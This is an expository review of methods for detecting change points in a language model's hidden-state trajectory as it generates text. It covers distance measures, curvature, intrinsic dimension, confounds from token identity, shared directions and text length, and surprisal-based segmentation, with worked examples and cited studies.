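# Change-point analysis of hidden states across the tokens a language model generates

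## What a trajectory of hidden states is, and what a change in it could mean

Change-point analysis is a branch of statistics that looks for positions where a sequence starts to behave differently, for instance where its average, its spread or the way it moves from one value to the next changes. Engineers apply it to sensor readings and economists to prices. A language model also produces a sequence as it writes, because for each token, or small piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can treat these lists as a time series and ask whether it breaks into distinct stretches, where the breaks fall, and whether the model's next words depend on what it computed there. If the breaks matter, anyone studying or monitoring a long generated text could use them to decide which positions to examine first.

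### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes all the tokens so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Suppose that somebody asks a model for two short paragraphs about honeybees, one on how they find flowers and one on how they get through winter, and the model writes:

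> A worker bee finds flowers by colour and scent. Back in the hive, she dances to show the others the way.
>
> In winter the colony stops flying. The bees cluster around the queen and shiver to keep her warm.

When the model generates "shiver", its input is the request and every token it has already generated, including the double newline between the paragraphs, which many models treat as a single token.

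Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model looks up in a table. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

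$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention and $m$ that of a small network that works on one position at a time. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. These vectors are large. Qwen3-32B, one of the open models that Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined, has 64 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers.

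Attention is the only part of the computation that brings in anything from other positions. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head gives a weight $\alpha_{tj}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $t$, according to how well a "query" vector at $t$ matches a "key" vector at $j$. The weights add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at $t$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, W h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

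in which $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. A mask blocks all later positions. In the honeybee text, a head at "her" can draw on the state at "queen", and any position in the second paragraph can draw on "bee" in the first or on the word "winter" in the request.

The model computes the hidden state at the double newline only after the double newline is in the text, and uses that state to generate the next token, "In". It generated the double newline one step earlier, using the state at the full stop after "way". An abrupt change in the hidden state at the double newline therefore comes too late to have caused the paragraph break, though it may affect the text that follows.

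### States in a row

A trajectory is the sequence of hidden states at one layer, in token order, with each token giving one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls this the horizontal trajectory, to distinguish it from the vertical trajectory, which follows a single token up through the layers. Change-point analysis of a generation uses the horizontal trajectory. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes a typical way to record it. The model first writes an answer of up to 512 tokens. It then processes the request and the finished answer again in a single pass, and the software stores the final-layer state at the last token of the request and at every token of the answer.

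The word "trajectory" suggests an object moving from one place to the next, which is a fair picture of the hidden state in a recurrent network, an older type of model. As Vaswani and colleagues describe it, the hidden state $h_t$ in such a network is a function of the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the input at position $t$. Everything the network retains from the past has to pass through that one vector, so a sudden change in it may well overwrite information permanently.

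A transformer has no such chain. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a transformer's hidden state does not depend on the preceding hidden states, although it is partly a function of the same inputs. This is true within a layer. The final-layer state at "winter" is not computed from the final-layer state at "In", but through attention it depends a good deal on the states of earlier tokens in the layers below. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, makes the stronger claim that the model "recomputes from full context at every position". In practice, as *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) notes, the software saves and reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it only has to process the newest position.

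A model can therefore retain earlier information even when its hidden state changes abruptly at one token. Suppose the state at the double newline in the honeybee text is far from the state at the full stop before it. The keys and values for "bee", "hive" and "dances" are unchanged, and every later position can still read them. The vector at the newline may contain little about dancing simply because the next word does not require it. Elhage and colleagues remark that information persists in the residual stream unless a layer actively deletes it, but this applies to a single token's passage through the layers, not to the change from one token to the next.

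The continuity between neighbouring states has to be measured, and it varies with the layer. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the states at three successive words in GPT-2, a small early model, and measured how well the line's direction matched the model's next movements. A score of 1 would mean movement along the same line (forwards or backwards), and random vectors would score about 0.03. At layer 6 of 12, the score was 0.44 for the current word and 0.10 for the word after it. At the final layer, it was 0.61 and stayed at 0.54 up to three words further on. On the same stories, the trajectory appears to have almost no direction beyond the next word at layer 6 but a much steadier one at the final layer, so any statement about a change in the trajectory needs to name the layer.

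### Where a model might prepare what comes next

Change points may help show when a model prepares for text it will generate later. At "scent", in the middle of the first paragraph, the hidden state may already contain some information about winter, which the model may adjust slightly at each token. Or the model may compute most of what it needs for the second paragraph at a few positions, and the double newline is an obvious candidate. In that case we would expect the hidden states to shift noticeably at those positions, so it is worth testing whether the model updates its representation of the coming text at detected change points.

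Finding information about upcoming content in a hidden state does not show that the model plans ahead, because the information may be there by accident. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something that is of no use at the current token but helps with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. Small models such as GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, but it mattered more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined this in Gemma 2, a more recent open model, by training a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The map relied more on features that serve the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features, which favours breadcrumbs.

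Some evidence also suggests that what a hidden state carries about later text depends on its position. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate a series of random samples with a comma after each. Information about future samples appeared from the early layers on at the commas, but only in the later layers at the samples themselves, after the model had processed the current token. This may be because a punctuation mark has little content of its own to process, though the experiment does not establish that. In *PARASCOPES* (2025), Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues found that the state at a paragraph break carried far more information about the next paragraph than the states just before it.

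But the relevant position may also lie outside the answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Over fifty attempts, the model chose far fewer topics than the base model did. The researchers then let the model answer freely, replaced the stored keys and values of the request with those from a request about a specific food, haggis, and asked whether somebody else had supplied the beginning of the answer. The model wrongly said that somebody had. The replacement had this effect at some point in the generation in all eight subject areas they tested. They conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the tokens of the request. A search for change points among only the generated tokens would miss a topic stored there.

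### Three claims that need different evidence

A report of a "boundary" in hidden states can mean that the vectors change abruptly at some position, that this change coincides with a text boundary such as the end of a sentence or paragraph, or that the model's later output depends on what it computed there. An abrupt change can occur away from any text boundary, and even when it occurs at one, the model's later output may not depend on what it computed there.

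An abrupt change at the double newline in the honeybee text has to stand out from the ordinary changes between neighbouring tokens, by some stated measure of distance. Neighbouring states always differ, if only because the residual stream begins with the token's own vector, and a newline is a very different token from a full stop. It also matters whether the states after the newline stay in a new region or go straight back, since a single outlying token would hardly count as the start of a new segment.

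Showing that changes in hidden states coincide with text boundaries requires boundaries marked without looking at the hidden states, and a count of both the boundaries without a change and the changes without a boundary. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran stories through Qwen3-4B and averaged several measures around the ends of sentences. The step size, or distance between successive states, peaked just after the sentence end, while the path through the states was straightest on the sentence's final word. This is good evidence that something regular happens at sentence ends, but the averages don't show how many equally large steps occur in the middle of sentences. Once He and colleagues took into account how well each word fitted the preceding ones in meaning and grammar, knowing that a word ended a sentence added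 little to the prediction of step size, but much more to the prediction of straightness. Because the study is observational, it doesn't show whether the model uses these changes.

Only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on the hidden state where the jump occurs. For the honeybee text, one could run the model on a second request that asks for a paragraph about honey instead of winter, copy the hidden state at the double newline from that run into the original run, and let the model continue. If the new paragraph is about honey, the output depended on that state. If it is still about winter, the model took its topic from elsewhere, most likely from the request, even if the jump at the newline was large.

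Ma and Rui carried out an experiment of this form on rhyming couplets. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information out of hidden states, to predict the rhyme word of the second line. In the largest model from each of three families, the probes did markedly better at the newline between the lines than at the first word after it. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, but replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well in both. These two models got the rhyme from that word through attention and made almost no use of the copy at the newline.

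The study used five pairs of prompts, so the uncertainty around the 63 per cent is wide (48 to 78). Ma and Rui also did not look for change points, so their result concerns information at a boundary and not a jump in the vectors. Still, a jump does not seem to be better evidence that a model uses information than a readable rhyme is, and two of the three large models did not use the rhyme that could be read from their vectors.

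### Reading a text and generating one

Barenholtz, and separately He and colleagues, fed existing stories to a model and recorded its states, so the model was reading tokens it had not generated. Much of the evidence on hidden-state boundaries comes from this kind of experiment, because human-written texts have known sentence ends and often human reading times.

A language model performs the same computation when it reads a text as when it generates one. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a model that rereads its own answer goes through the same states as when it wrote it, apart from rounding. This is why the two-pass recording in *The Geometry of Thought* is valid. Reading another writer's text still differs from generating, because the text often contains tokens the model would not have generated, whereas a generating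 model draws each token from its own probabilities.

For models trained as assistants, it matters whether they wrote the text they are processing. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five such models process answers to the same twenty questions, and each model was more certain of the next token in its own answers than in those of any other model. They also averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct according to how surprising the latest token was, and found that these averages lay in nearly perpendicular directions for the model's own text and for another model's, even with the same chat format. A detector tuned on hidden states from reading could therefore rely on the wrong directions when the model writes.

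Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found something similar over the course of a whole answer. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in an image caption and measured, at each token, how closely its hidden states' grouping of the captions matched a vision model's grouping of the images. The score went through recognisable stretches as the model gave a generic opening, repeated the request, recalled facts and then described the scene. This pattern disappeared when a different model processed the same text, so the words alone did not determine it. The curves are averages over 1,024 captions and do not show change points in any single answer.

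Model size probably affects how far results from reading carry over to generation. In the comparison by Asvin G. and Lindsey, the extra certainty about a model's own text was close to zero at around 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. He et al. used a model with 4 billion parameters and Barenholtz used models with under 1 billion, so their findings come from model sizes at which reading and generation seem to differ least.

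## Measuring how far the hidden state moves between tokens

*Chaos in reason* points out that there is no canonical way to measure the distance between two hidden states. Researchers use a few measures, which can lead to different conclusions about whether the hidden state changed abruptly at a given token. In the formulas below, $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ at a fixed layer.

### Single tokens and windows

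The simplest signal compares each state with the one before it. He and colleagues use the cosine distance,

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\|h_t\|\,\|h_{t-1}\|}$$

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the lengths of the vectors. It responds strongly to individual words, because each word brings its own content into the state. A change of topic that takes fifty tokens may not produce a single large value.

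An alternative is to average the $w$ states before a position and the $w$ states from that position on, and take the distance between the two averages:

$$D_t = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w}^{t-1} h_i,\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t}^{t+w-1} h_i\Big)$$

A small example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose that states have only two coordinates and that a text of twenty tokens is about bees in summer up to token 14 and about winter from token 15. Every winter token has the state (0, 1). Every summer token has the state (1, 0) except token 6, the word "snow" used in a comparison, which has the state (0, 1). With windows of four tokens, the two measures have the following values.

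| Token | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to previous state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between windows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The odd word causes two jumps in the consecutive distance, one at the word itself and one at the next token, and both are as large as the jump at the real change of subject. The window measure averages four states, so the window containing the odd word has an average of (0.75, 0.25). This still points almost the same way as (1, 0), so the distance stays at 0.05 for as long as the word is in either window. At token 15 the two window averages are orthogonal and the distance reaches 1.

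Using windows blurs the position of the change, since the values at tokens 14 and 16 are also high. The measure can miss a segment much shorter than the window, and it needs several tokens after $t$, so it isn't available when the model generates token $t$. *Chaos in reason* nevertheless used 16-token windows to compare pairs of generations that started from almost identical inputs, because distances between single states were noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly.

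### Comparing every token with every other

Both measures use only nearby tokens. A similarity matrix contains the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens, $S_{ij} = \cos(h_i, h_j)$, with the tokens in order along both axes. A stretch of tokens with similar states appears as a bright square on the diagonal, and a corner where two squares meet suggests a boundary. In the twenty-token example, tokens 1 to 14 form one square and tokens 15 to 20 form another. Token 6 appears as a thin dark line through the first square, but its state is similar to those of tokens 15 to 20. The matrix therefore shows the hidden state returning to an earlier direction, which distances between consecutive tokens cannot show.

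*Chaos in reason* drew matrices of this kind for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, keeping only a fixed share of pairs, such as the closest 3 per cent. At the last layer, blocks appeared along the diagonal, and the transitions between them often coincided with changes of subject in the text. The paper judged this by inspecting plots and did not count how many blocks matched. Some plots also had stripes or grids, which came from numbered suggestions and repeated templates in the answer. A regular format can therefore produce a strong pattern without any change of subject.

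### A running average

Staub, Rabe and colleagues (2025), in *Coherence in the brain unfolds across separable temporal regimes*, needed a signal for gradual change to compare with the brain activity of a person listening to crime stories. They fed the stories to Llama-3.3-70B and computed a leaky average of its hidden states, in which older words fade, together with the rate at which that average changes:

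$$g_t = \rho\, g_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\, h_t, \qquad \delta_t = \|g_t - g_{t-1}\|$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives $\delta_t = (1-\rho)\,\|h_t - g_{t-1}\|$. The rate of change is a scaled-down distance between the new state and the average of past states. It doesn't depend on future tokens, so it can be computed while a model generates.

An odd word and a lasting change produce the same initial response in $\delta$, and only the values at later tokens distinguish them. With $\rho = 0.9$ in the bee example, $\delta$ is 0.14 at "snow" and drops to 0.01 at the next token. It is also 0.14 at the change to winter, but it is still 0.12 one token later because the average has barely moved toward the new hidden states. With $\rho = 0.5$, the two cases produce nearly identical values, so the size of $\delta$ can't distinguish them when the memory is too short.

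Staub and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.90. Their signal predicted brain activity most consistently across stories at around 0.10 to 0.20. They attribute the weaker results elsewhere to the trace having almost no memory at lower values and being over-smoothed at higher ones. At $\rho = 0.2$, the newest word makes up 80 per cent of the average and the word before it another 16 per cent, so even at its best setting the signal they call "drift" is close to the plain step from one word to the next. Brain data from one listener also don't show which memory length is best for dividing up the text a model generates.

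### Turning and local dimension

Curvature concerns the direction of movement rather than its size. He and colleagues compare the step into a state with the step out of it:

$$c_t = 1 - \cos\big(h_t - h_{t-1},\; h_{t+1} - h_t\big)$$

Curvature is 0 when the state continues in a straight line, 1 when it turns at a right angle and 2 when it reverses completely. A small step and a large step in the same direction have the same curvature, so curvature alone cannot show that the state has moved far. The word "snow" in the example scores 2 because the state moves away and then comes straight back.

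A curvature above 1 is expected even when successive states are unrelated. If three successive states are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the cosine between the two steps is −0.5, because the steps share the middle state with opposite signs. The curvature is then 1.5. A trajectory without any continuity would score about 1.5 everywhere, so 1.5 is the baseline for judging whether a stretch is straight.

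Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the states around a given state occupy. He and colleagues use a method called TwoNN, which takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\Big)^{-1}$$

When points lie along a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is often much farther away than its nearest. In a space of many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero and the estimated dimension is large. For each word, He and colleagues apply this to the 100 nearest word states in the same story. These neighbours are close in the vector space but may come from anywhere in the text, so the measure does not depend on word order. In a generation of 300 words, a neighbourhood would cover a third of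 the text. A rise in local dimension at some word shows that its state lies in a more complicated region, but does not show that a new segment has begun.

### Jumps that come from the token itself

At the first layer, the change from one state to the next mostly reflects the change of token. *Chaos in reason* found that first-layer states of different tokens were almost perpendicular, those of repeated tokens were identical, and the matrices consisted mostly of isolated points. The word "the" occurs in both paragraphs of the honeybee text, and at an early layer its states would resemble each other more than they resemble the states of neighbouring tokens.

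The problem also appears beyond the early layers. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When they clustered the autoencoders' codes for a short story, the clusters mostly grouped the same or related words from all over the text, instead of stretches of the story. Partly for this reason, they developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which separates lasting context from what the current token adds.

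Token identity matters most where one would look for boundaries. A fair test of a large step at a double newline would compare it with the steps at other newlines, such as those between the lines of a list that stays on one subject.

### Shared directions and oversized values

Hidden states may also share a large component, which makes cosine distance understate how far they move. Each state can be written as $h_t = c + x_t$, where $c$ is the same for every token and $x_t$ varies. If $c$ is perpendicular to the varying parts and three times as long, two states whose varying parts are perpendicular to each other have a cosine distance of only $1 - 9/10 = 0.1$, compared with 1 for the varying parts alone. If the varying part reverses completely, the distance between the states is still only 0.2.

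Using another layer probably won't solve this. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) grouped states by the token that came next and tracked each group's average through the layers of two models. The averages' alignment with the mean direction changed little from layer to layer.

Subtracting a mean vector removes what the states have in common, but the result depends on which mean is used. He and colleagues standardise every coordinate within each story, which includes subtracting the story's own mean. Lubana and colleagues subtract a mean before drawing similarity maps, and in another analysis they subtract the average over many texts at the same position. A single text's mean depends on its content and can't be computed until the text is finished. In the bee example, the mean is (0.65, 0.35), and subtracting it makes the summer and winter states point in opposite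 directions. This raises the cosine distance between them from 1 to 2, although the Euclidean distance stays the same.

Transformers also tend to produce a few very large coordinates at a few positions, often at the first token. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the 5,000 others are around 1, that coordinate accounts for more than 99 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the state will look far from its neighbours whatever its other coordinates are. Scaling each vector to length 1 does not help, because the large coordinate still dominates the direction.

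Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the text) helps more. If the spike occurs once in 1,000 tokens, its share of the squared length falls to roughly 17 per cent. But coordinates that hardly vary, and may be mostly noise, then count as much as the others. He and colleagues standardised the states for cosine distance and curvature but used the original states for local dimension.

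### Reducing dimensions and choosing which states to sample

Many analyses first compress the states, commonly with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which they vary most. This removes noise and speeds up later calculations, but those directions may reflect token type or position, and the change of interest may lie in a direction that the analysis discards. The result also depends heavily on which components are selected. Lubana and colleagues, for example, had models read random walks over a three-by-three grid of words, computed three principal components and plotted whichever neighbouring pair best showed the grid. That is reasonable when the shape is known beforehand, but someone looking for unknown boundaries has no known shape to guide the selection.

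The spacing of the samples matters too. He and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens in a word, and they count punctuation as part of the word it follows. The full stop after "way" in the honeybee text would share a state with "way", so the averaging would partly hide a jump at the full stop.

A further step is to use one vector per sentence. *Chaos in reason* computed these vectors by running a separate encoder on the finished text. Distances between sentence vectors rose more gradually than distances between single hidden states, which rose in abrupt bursts. The same generation can therefore look smooth or jumpy depending on whether the distances are between sentence vectors or single hidden states. Sentence vectors from an external encoder also describe the text, not the model's internal computation.

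Averaging hidden states across tokens has some support as a way to represent the meaning of a passage. Wang and colleagues argue that a model's semantic information is spread over the tokens it generates rather than held in one state. They also warn against treating the states of generated tokens as a simple continuation of those in the request. A window that covers the end of the request and the start of the answer would mix the two, which could be enough to produce a boundary there.

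### States change with position

Change-point methods usually assume that the statistics within a segment stay constant or follow a known pattern. Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large collection of texts. In both models, the statistics depended on a token's position in the text.

They first estimated how many directions the states occupy at each position. For a given position $t$ they took the states of $M$ different texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed the matrix $G_t$ of cosine similarities between texts. Their estimate is

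$$\hat d(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\|G_t\|_F^2 - M}$$

where $\|G_t\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. This is one divided by the average squared similarity between two different texts. If the states spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the result is about $k$. It rose steadily with position, whereas it stayed nearly constant after the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

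Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the states contain more and more information. That is plausible, but the formula does not subtract a mean, so part of the rise could come from a shared direction that weakens as the text goes on. If a shared direction accounts for half of each state's squared length, the estimate cannot exceed 4, however varied the remainder is.

The second measurement, the similarity between a hidden state and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, varied noticeably with position. The same similarity may therefore be ordinary at token 50 and unusual at token 400, which makes a single threshold for all positions hard to justify.

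Finally, they measured how much of a state can be built by combining earlier ones. They subtracted the average state at each position, projected each state onto the space spanned by the preceding $w$ states, and compared the variance of the projections with that of the originals over many texts. With a context of 500 tokens, the projections kept up to 80 per cent of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions would capture only about 12 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096 dimensions, and about 22 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, whose states have 2,304.

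The projection uses the new state itself to find the best mixture of earlier states, so a figure of 80 per cent does not mean that 80 per cent of the new state was predictable in advance. If a model abruptly returned to a subject from 400 tokens earlier, the projection would explain the new state very well even though the trajectory had just jumped.

The steady trend is the main danger for change-point analysis. An algorithm that describes a trajectory as a series of flat segments will cut a smooth slope into steps, because each extra cut improves the fit. One precaution is to subtract the average state at each position. Another is to compare the similarity matrix with a control that Lubana and colleagues built by replacing each entry with the average for all pairs of tokens the same distance apart. The control keeps the general tendency of nearby tokens to be alike but has no blocks. Blocks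 in a real text should stand out against it. This is a harder test than comparison with shuffled tokens, which would make almost any coherent text look structured.

### Longer generations have different shapes

Length can distort a comparison between two whole trajectories, as Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, demonstrated. They wanted to know whether models trained to reason step by step only compute for longer on hard problems or also follow a different kind of path. Their main measure was directness, the distance between the start and end of a trajectory divided by the length of the path between them:

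$$D = \frac{\|h_T - h_0\|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|}$$

A straight path has a directness of 1. Directness falls as a path gets longer, even if the way of moving stays the same. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. If the states instead scatter around a fixed centre, the start and end are about one step apart however long the path is, so directness falls faster, in proportion to $1/T$. Models write more on harder problems, so their trajectories on those problems will look less direct even if the hidden state moves in the same way.

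Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. They then compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, running each model five times per problem and recording every tenth hidden state at five layers. To correct for length, they fitted directness to the logarithm of the number of tokens, separately for each model and layer, and kept only the variation in directness that the fit did not explain.

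On programming problems the correction reversed the result. The median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before it and +0.41 after it. Harder problems had seemed to send these models on a more roundabout path, but for their length the paths were more direct. The corrected medians in all three areas were:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
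|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Only programming shows a clear difference between the two kinds of model. Length also affected other measures. For the reasoning models on programming, the correlation between difficulty and TwoNN dimension went from −0.41 to +0.03, and the correlation between difficulty and the number of principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance went from +0.65 to +0.18.

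The results depend on how directness is corrected for length. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to the logarithm and compared the models' corrected scores. Fitting to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, gave almost the same ranking of models as the logarithm (correlation 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave a ranking unrelated to the original (−0.003), and matching problems of similar length largely reversed the original ranking (−0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied.

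They also measured how much the curvature varies along a path. The ranking was more stable for this measure, but the median for reasoning models on programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the measure still correlated with length under the main correction. The evidence that length distorts the raw numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular corrected value. In some areas, the result also depends on the layer. On satisfiability problems, the corrected correlation for reasoning models ran from −0.30 at the lowest-scoring layer to +0.49 at the highest, while on programming it was positive at every layer.

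Gjølbye and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states that might cause the effect. They trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the states of one reasoning model and removed the directions the probes used. After three rounds of removal on programming problems, the probes could detect almost nothing about difficulty, but the corrected correlation only changed from 0.4829 to 0.4828. Adding the difficulty direction to the states during generation had no more effect than adding a random one.

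These results count against a simple link between readable difficulty and the shape of the path, but both tests are rather weak. Directness adds up differences over 3,584 dimensions in that model, so removing three of them would hardly change it unless the movement were concentrated in those three. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the distances between states, so any effect would have to come through the model's later computation or the text it writes.

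Comparing windows of equal length within a generation avoids the problem of differing lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues divided the answers into windows of 100 tokens and compared those in which the model often changed its strategy with those in which it rarely did. On programming problems, directness differed significantly in five of seven models, but the differences were small. They recorded only every tenth state, so each window contained about ten points, and a change lasting a few tokens could fall between them. Segments between detected change points rarely have equal lengths, so comparing their directness or dimension requires the same care as comparing whole answers. A 40-token segment will tend to look more direct than a 400-token one even if the model moves through both in the same way.

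## Signals from the model's predictions: surprise and changes in the expected outcome

Distances between hidden states reflect every change in those states, including changes that don't affect what the model writes. Signals based on the model's predictions instead measure how improbable each token was, or how much it changed the answer the model was likely to reach. These signals don't require access to hidden states, so they also work for commercial models whose providers return token probabilities.

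### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. The model computes the probability of the token at $t$ from the final-layer state at $t-1$, so the hidden state at $t$ does not affect that token's surprisal.

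Surprisal also depends on which word comes next, so it can miss uncertainty in the hidden state. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) illustrates this with garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into an interpretation that a later word overturns. The verb "lit" creates such an ambiguity. Distances between hidden states revealed the ambiguity, but surprisal did not, because the next word, "by", triggered no garden-path effect.

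Bayesian surprise measures a change of belief. Let $\theta$ stand for something the reader is unsure about, such as the topic of a paragraph. The Bayesian surprise of a token is the divergence between the beliefs about $\theta$ after the token and before it:

$$B_t = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x_{\le t}) \log \frac{p(\theta \mid x_{\le t})}{p(\theta \mid x_{<t})}$$

*A Rational Model of Incremental Argument Interpretation* uses the term in this strict sense. The unknown is whether a Swedish sentence puts its subject or object first. The researchers used 16,552 annotated clauses to estimate the probability of each order at four points in a sentence. They then used the change from one point to the next to predict how long people take to read each part.

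Suppose that the second paragraph of the honeybee text is equally likely to be about winter or honey. The token "In" has probability 0.6 if the topic is winter and 0.1 if it is honey, so its overall probability is 0.35 and its surprisal is 1.05 nats. After "In" appears, the probability of winter rises to 0.86, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.28 nats. An opening word with probability 0.01 under either topic has a higher surprisal, 4.61 nats, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because both topics remain equally likely.

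Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

$$B_t = s_t - \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x_{\le t})\,\big[-\log p(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\big]$$

The subtracted term is the average surprisal the token would have for a reader who already knew the topic, with each possible topic weighted by the updated beliefs. This term can't be negative, so a token's Bayesian surprise never exceeds its surprisal. A token with high surprisal may change the beliefs a lot or only a little.

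Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 measures from neuroscience and psychology and sorted them into four groups. Surprisal fits their "prediction surprise" and the divergence their "information gain surprise". A third group, which matters here, measures the probability that the environment itself has changed, and the fourth corrects for how confident the observer was. In their framework, the environment changes at each step with a small probability $p_c$, and a change replaces its parameters with new ones drawn from a prior distribution. If the latest observation has probability $P_{\text{old}}$ under the current beliefs and $P_{\text{new}}$ after a fresh start, the probability that a change has just occurred is

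$$\frac{p_c\,P_{\text{new}}}{p_c\,P_{\text{new}} + (1-p_c)\,P_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a change at each token is $p_c = 0.01$. If a token has probability 0.02 whether the current segment continues or a new one starts, the probability of a change stays at 1 per cent, however surprising the token is. If the token is ten times as probable when a new segment starts, the probability of a change rises to only 9 per cent. One surprising token is therefore weak evidence of a change point unless it is also typical of a new segment.

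Surprisal is popular mainly because the model already computes the probabilities needed to calculate it. For Bayesian surprise, the researcher has to choose $\theta$ and find a way to estimate the model's probability distribution over it.

### Cutting a text at surprising tokens

Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, introduced surprisal thresholds as a way for language models to segment text. They call their signal "Bayesian surprise", but their formula is the one for surprisal. In *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), people listened to three stories and marked where one event ended and another began. The boundaries they marked coincided with brief rises in Bayesian surprise computed from GPT-2's predictions, but not with surprisal. Fountas and colleagues cite this study to support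 their method, even though the method uses surprisal.

Their system, EM-LLM, lets a model work with texts longer than it can normally process. It divides older text into segments, stores the keys and values of their tokens, and retrieves the segments that best match the current query. To find the segments, it first marks every token whose surprisal exceeds a moving threshold:

$$s_t > \mu + \gamma\,\sigma$$

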